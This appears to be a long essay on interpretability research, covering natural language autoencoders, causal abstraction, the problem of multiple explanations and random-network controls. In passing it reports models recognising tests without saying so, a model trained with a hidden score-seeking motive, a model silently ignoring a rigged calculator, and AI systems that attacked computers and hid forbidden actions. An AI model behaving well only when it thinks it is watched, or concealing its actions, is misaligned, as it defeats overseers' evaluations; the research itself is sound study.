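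They also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit, the word that would end the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two, "rabbit" disappeared from its rhymes, and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

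The method has helped to explain at least one unexpected behaviour in a real model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text for one such conversation kept referring to a Russian-speaking user, starting before anything in the conversation suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

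Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude often takes a situation to be a test without saying so. The signs appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations Anthropic examined. There is no independent record of what a model takes a situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether this rate changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. These checks show that the rate responds to the right things, but its exact value depends on how many tokens one samples, so 26 per cent shouldn't be taken literally.

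In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek high scores from the program that rated its answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new method and in less than 3 per cent with other tools.

The main weakness is that the verbaliser makes things up. For the couplet, its text quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, and for a passage on Korean history it named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. Readers can check such claims against the prompt, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may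 infer things that the activations don't contain. *LatentQA* and similar methods train a model to answer questions about activations. This lets researchers ask specific questions, but the question itself can suggest a plausible answer.

The text also doesn't show how the model arrives at its next step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes what the activations encode at one point and can't reveal which algorithm the model uses. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's higher-level description suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. They tested this with a lower-level method, an attribution graph, which showed the model drawing more strongly on its own earlier result than on the calculator's. Another reason to use the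 two methods together is that the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so it can't cover a whole afternoon of an agent's work.

### Beliefs, goals and Marr's levels

"It behaved well because it thought this was a test" explains an action by a belief. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. Christian List, who with Menzies replied to Kim's argument against higher-level causes, defends such explanations for AI systems in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be. Dennett counts any system that we can usefully predict in these terms as an agent. List treats successful predictions only as evidence of agency, just as successful explanations by gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

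List argues that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals suits such questions because it presents the action as a choice between options. He considers a description of the algorithm correct too, but often less useful. He also thinks engineers have reason to design systems whose behaviour follows from stable beliefs and goals.

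One objection is that chatbots give different answers to different people, so they may have no stable beliefs that an explanation could cite. List agrees with the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that this is largely an empirical question. He also applies the difference-making test from his reply to Kim, checking whether the agent would have acted differently without the belief.

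The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 come close to an experiment of this kind. When Lindsey's team weakened the model's representation of being in a test, misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. So in only about one in twelve cases had the model behaved well because it believed it was in a test. In most of the others it behaved well anyway, so it would be a mistake to cite the belief to explain its behaviour. The true share could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the belief.

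List's case is weaker when he applies a claim about people to language models. He argues that individual brain states are too fine-grained to control what someone does, so only beliefs and intentions can serve as controls. In a network, researchers can control refusals by changing the activations along one direction. The activations leave nothing out, whether we call that direction a low-level variable or a higher-level one. If it is low-level, then the low level does contain a control. If we call it higher-level because many patterns of activations have the same value along it, then the higher level is a summary of the lower.

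Marr's levels offer another way to organise higher-level explanations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommended them to interpretability researchers and used deception as an example. At the top level, researchers ask what would count as lying for an AI system and what purpose lying serves. At the middle level, they ask how the model represents the truth and combines that representation with an intention to deceive, and at the bottom level, which components do this. He, Achterberg and colleagues observed that most research at the time concerned the bottom level, while the top level, which they called "perhaps primary", had received little attention.

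They also argue from emergence that lower-level descriptions reveal little about a network's behaviour. One of their examples is a flock of birds. They write that nobody could discover the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying an individual bird. That is true if the bird is alone in a cage, but the rule describes what each bird does when it has neighbours. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation, the flock formed because every simulated bird followed a few rules of this sort. The example therefore explains a flock at the lower level, by its parts and how they react to one another.

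### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal or stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, told Wiblin in an interview that he thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead.

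The team gave several reasons. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. Newer models also showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. And team members thought that advanced AI might arrive within two to five years, so they particularly valued work that would be useful by then.

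Hendrycks, who had left interpretability off his list of open problems in AI safety years before, replied that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. The outcome fits his view that complex systems don't reduce to simple mechanisms, but we would also expect it if the work were possible and took longer than a few years. Another commenter on the announcement had the opposite worry, that demanding practical results within ten years discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

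Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritized work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less, and monitors that inspect activations directly are more urgently needed. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".

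Neither team's reasons amount to the argument from emergence, because neither argued that a network's weights, input and activations fail to determine its decisions. Both teams still work with activations, and DeepMind's team said it could not rule out that the more ambitious programme would succeed with more time and investment.

The obstacles that DeepMind's team listed are also mostly practical. They include the errors that autoencoders leave behind, the length of agents' work, and self-repair, in which some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others. Self-repair is an interaction that makes experiments harder to interpret, but researchers know about it because they traced it inside networks. The team listed superposition first, but ten months later Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for it, partly because their tools were weak. If he is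 right, at least one reason for giving up on complete explanations had more to do with the tools than with the networks.

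## How to tell whether a higher-level description is true of a network

If people need higher-level descriptions to understand what a network did, they also need a way to tell true descriptions from merely plausible ones. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file, its operator might conclude that it mistook the working folder for the backup. Someone could come up with this plausible explanation without knowing anything about the agent's activations. The most precise proposed test is causal abstraction, which involves changing a network's activations and checking whether the description predicts the results.

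*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that a network's weights and activations account for everything it does but don't help anyone understand it. A simple algorithm might help, if it is a faithful simplification of the network and not a "just-so" story.

### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

The definition compares two causal models, each of which consists of some variables and rules for how they depend on one another. One is the network, whose variables are its activations. The other is the proposed algorithm, which has far fewer variables. A map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

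τ(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after ω(*i*)

For an algorithm to be a true description of a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the algorithm.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers between 0 and 9, *a* + *b* + *c*. Suppose someone thinks that it first works out *S* = *a* + *b*, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *c*. The test has three steps:

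1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of those neurons. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), for which it would normally answer 6.
3. During this second run, replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones. *S* is now 9 and *c* is still 3, so the network should answer 12.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 would rule out some rival hypotheses, but a single test leaves others standing:

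| What the neurons store | Answer with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two adds 6 to the answer. The second test separates all five hypotheses. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer can easily test all one million pairs. If the network gives the predicted answer every time, and the neurons that supposedly store *c* pass the same kind of test, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares much the same five possibilities in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers.

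In probing, an older method, researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity such as *a* + *b* from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Interchange interventions test whether the network uses the information, because inserting the stored value changes the answer only if later parts of the network respond to it.

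Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to language. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an older language model, got 88 per cent right on new sentences, while one with a simpler design got 46 per cent. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure, which compares matching phrases and combines the results. They found no such structure in the simpler network.

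Two variables can share the same neurons. In the adding network, one neuron might store 0.6*S* + 0.8*c* and another 0.6*c* − 0.8*S*. The network can still add correctly by taking 1.4 times the first and subtracting 0.2 times the second, which gives *S* + *c*. But copying just the first neuron from the (4, 5, 6) run gives an answer of 14.4, and copying just the second gives 6.6. To change *S* alone, one has to calculate *S* and *c* from the two neurons, replace *S*, and convert back to neuron values, which gives an answer of 12.

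Converting the neurons' values in this way rotates the axes used to measure activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that finds the right rotation through training, and in one experiment the network then matched the algorithm on every test. The method made causal abstraction much more widely useful, but it also gave researchers more freedom to find what they were looking for.

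### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tests like these leave only one explanation. It used networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of explanations. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It had learned "exclusive or", which means answering 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

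Several algorithms can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output but can have different intermediate results. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first algorithm and both fail in the second.

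Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave the right answers when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways of labelling each circuit's neurons with logical steps that fitted the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 altogether. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with just two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

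Larger networks had more explanations. As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

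The very high counts come partly from what the study accepted as an explanation. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "yes", then "yes" means that at least one input is 1. If we set the limit at 1.5, it means that both are. Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no variables, so both labels could pass, although a better description is that the activation is the number of inputs equal to 1. This doesn't account for the 85 circuits or the matches for two different algorithms.

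Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A chatbot has to do many things, which may reduce the number further. But the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears in large models should demonstrate it.

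They also ask whether having several explanations matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so they don't have to choose between them. Explanations of a chatbot could easily differ in their predictions, though. Suppose one person thinks that a model refuses requests because it recognises danger, and another thinks that it reacts to the word "poison". If every dangerous request in their tests contains that word, both explanations fit the results. A request for a bomb recipe that doesn't contain the word would show which one is wrong.

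### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated the map between network and algorithm may be. They proved that, without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

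- There are no more possible inputs than one could put in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from the adding network's activations. When the test replaces *S* with its value from (4, 5, 6), the map can compute the required answer, 12, and select any activations that make the network output 12. The test therefore succeeds even if the network never computes *a* + *b*.

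Experiments showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of short lists of numbers and has to output "true" if the lists match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. With the most complicated maps, the outputs of a network whose weights were still random matched those of an algorithm for this task on more than 80 per cent of interventions.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on the GPT-2 circuit's task, naming the person who receives something. Only the two larger of the four models had learned the task. But with a complicated map, models of all four sizes with random weights agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm.

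Simple maps gave more sensible results. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task, so they knew in advance which one it had learned. With a linear map, which can only rotate or mirror the activations, the network matched the algorithm it had learned on every intervention and the other algorithm on about 75 per cent of them. With a complicated map, it matched both almost equally well.

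A linear map may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but an unrestricted map will find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues don't know of a principled compromise, and conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks store information.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Restricting researchers to linear maps is the obvious remedy, but even linear maps can find false pathways. In one example from *Parasite Features* (2026), a flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map had linked unrelated features so that together they imitated the variable the researchers were looking for. There is also less reason now to be confident that language models store causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025)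 reported no known case of a large language model storing one non-linearly, although there were examples in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that language models also use more complicated representations.

It also helps to test the map on new inputs. In the Pythia experiments, the same names could appear in both the training and the test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they could no longer match the algorithm to a network with random weights. They could still match it to the trained network, perfectly with a complicated map and fairly well with a linear one. A map that only memorises what to do for particular names fails this test. But researchers have to think of the right difference between the two sets, since testing on new sentences that could reuse the same names had not revealed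 the problem.

More varied interventions can also help. In the dead salmon paper, Meloux and colleagues give a minimal example. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two neurons, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Someone looking for a circuit by setting all other neurons to 0 will find that *A* alone is enough, that *B* alone is enough, and that both together work too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because *A* and *B* are exactly alike. Changing one neuron at a time when *X* is 0 settles the matter:

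| Proposed circuit | Predicted output if *A* is set to 1 | Predicted output if *B* is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 1 | 1 |

The real network outputs 1 in both cases, so only the third circuit is right. An exact explanation that fails a new test is ruled out permanently, so adding tests can only shorten the list of candidates. In a large network, however, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it. Until they know, Meloux and colleagues want them to report every explanation that still fits, instead of presenting one as the answer.

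Even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm may not show where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that locating them requires an additional condition, that each of the algorithm's variables is assigned its own separate group of the network's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that several maps between the same network and the same algorithm can be valid.

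### Random networks as a control group

The dead salmon paper also recommends running each method on networks with random weights. These have learned nothing, so they show what score the method gives when there is no learned mechanism to find. If *r* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (1 + *B*)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so 20 random networks can be enough for the check.

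Meloux and colleagues applied it to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks each time:

| What the probe tried to read | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive, from BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
| The part of speech of each word, from BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
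| The latitude and longitude of places, from a small Pythia model | The last layers clearly beat the random networks |

In the third result, a probe could already predict about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. So the model does learn something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Earlier researchers had taken successful probes of this kind as a sign that language models build a map of the world.

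Comparison with a random network is still a weak test, because two incompatible explanations of a trained network could both pass it, as the two algorithms for "exclusive or" might.

### From a successful intervention to a mechanism

In November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposed a sequence of questions for researchers who want to claim they have found a mechanism. They should ask whether neurons, features or something else is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information they have found, what each part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same when the network or the task changes. At every stage, they should also ask how much the result depends on how they measured it.

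An experiment on mice shows why knowing what each part does isn't enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Studying either side alone would not have revealed this, although the researchers still found it by disturbing the parts.

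What stays the same across networks and during training bears most directly on the choice of level. The paper cites studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, although different components carried it out. In such cases it is better to describe the algorithm, because an explanation that names particular components holds for only one network at one moment. But the algorithm can also differ between networks that do the same task. Two networks that do modular addition may use different procedures, known as the clock and the pizza, so a detailed description of one may be false of the other.

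The paper offers these questions as a guide and doesn't test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. Its most useful advice is to treat the level of description as a hypothesis. Researchers who get a good result with features could check whether single neurons or larger patterns of activity explain the behaviour just as well, but they tend to assume that features are the right level.

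### When fine detail can be ignored

Interventions can show that a description works in the cases researchers have tried. People worried about rare failures also want to know how much damage the details it omits could do. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to answer this with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which details matter at which scale.

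A magnet, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, each of which acts like a tiny magnet and influences its neighbours. Physicists group the atoms into small blocks and describe each block by a single value. They work out how strongly the blocks must influence one another to produce the same large-scale behaviour, then repeat the process with larger blocks. Some quantities in the description grow with each step, and physicists call these relevant. Others shrink. One that halves at each step falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten, so a description of the whole magnet can leave it out.

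If something similar worked for networks, researchers could say which features matter at a given level of detail and put a limit on the combined effect of everything else. Woodward's condition also defines when lower-level details are irrelevant, but checking it means varying those details in every possible way. A limit derived from theory would cover untested cases. Such a limit might also help with proofs about networks, which currently have to assume that many small errors add up in the worst possible way.

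Physicists can order the details of a magnet by size, but nobody knows the corresponding order for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, such as the length of text over which a property stays constant. A topic or a speaker's tone may last for pages, while a grammatical detail matters for a few words. Another candidate is how finely a sparse autoencoder divides its features. Ideally, the division would stop at the finest distinctions the network has learned, but researchers would first have to find out what those are.

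Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda. They don't claim that networks satisfy the strict mathematical conditions physicists use, and a network may have no clean separation between important and unimportant detail. In that case, there might be no short description guaranteed to capture everything important, but any detail a description omitted would remain in the activations.

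### Too many explanations instead of none

The second premise of the argument from emergence is that nobody can explain the behaviour of a complex system at its lowest level. In these studies, researchers knew every weight in a network and found thousands of higher-level explanations that fit it. Their difficulty was choosing the right one, not accounting for behaviour that the weights and activations left undetermined. The best remedies found so far involve more experiments on the activations.

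We can test an explanation of a refusal in the same way. Suppose we think a chatbot declined a request because it judged it dangerous. We can swap the activations that supposedly represent danger between that run and one on a harmless question, much as Arditi and colleagues added and removed a direction, and see whether the chatbot now answers the original request and refuses the harmless question. Then we can repeat the test with new subjects and wording, compare the results with those from random networks, and check whether a simpler explanation, such as a reaction to one alarming word, explains the results just as well. Natural language autoencoders need similar checks, which is why their inventors changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and looked at what the model then wrote.

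People may well need the word "danger" to understand the refusal. But the evidence that the model refused because of danger, rather than something that usually accompanies it, comes from changing the activations and observing the effect.
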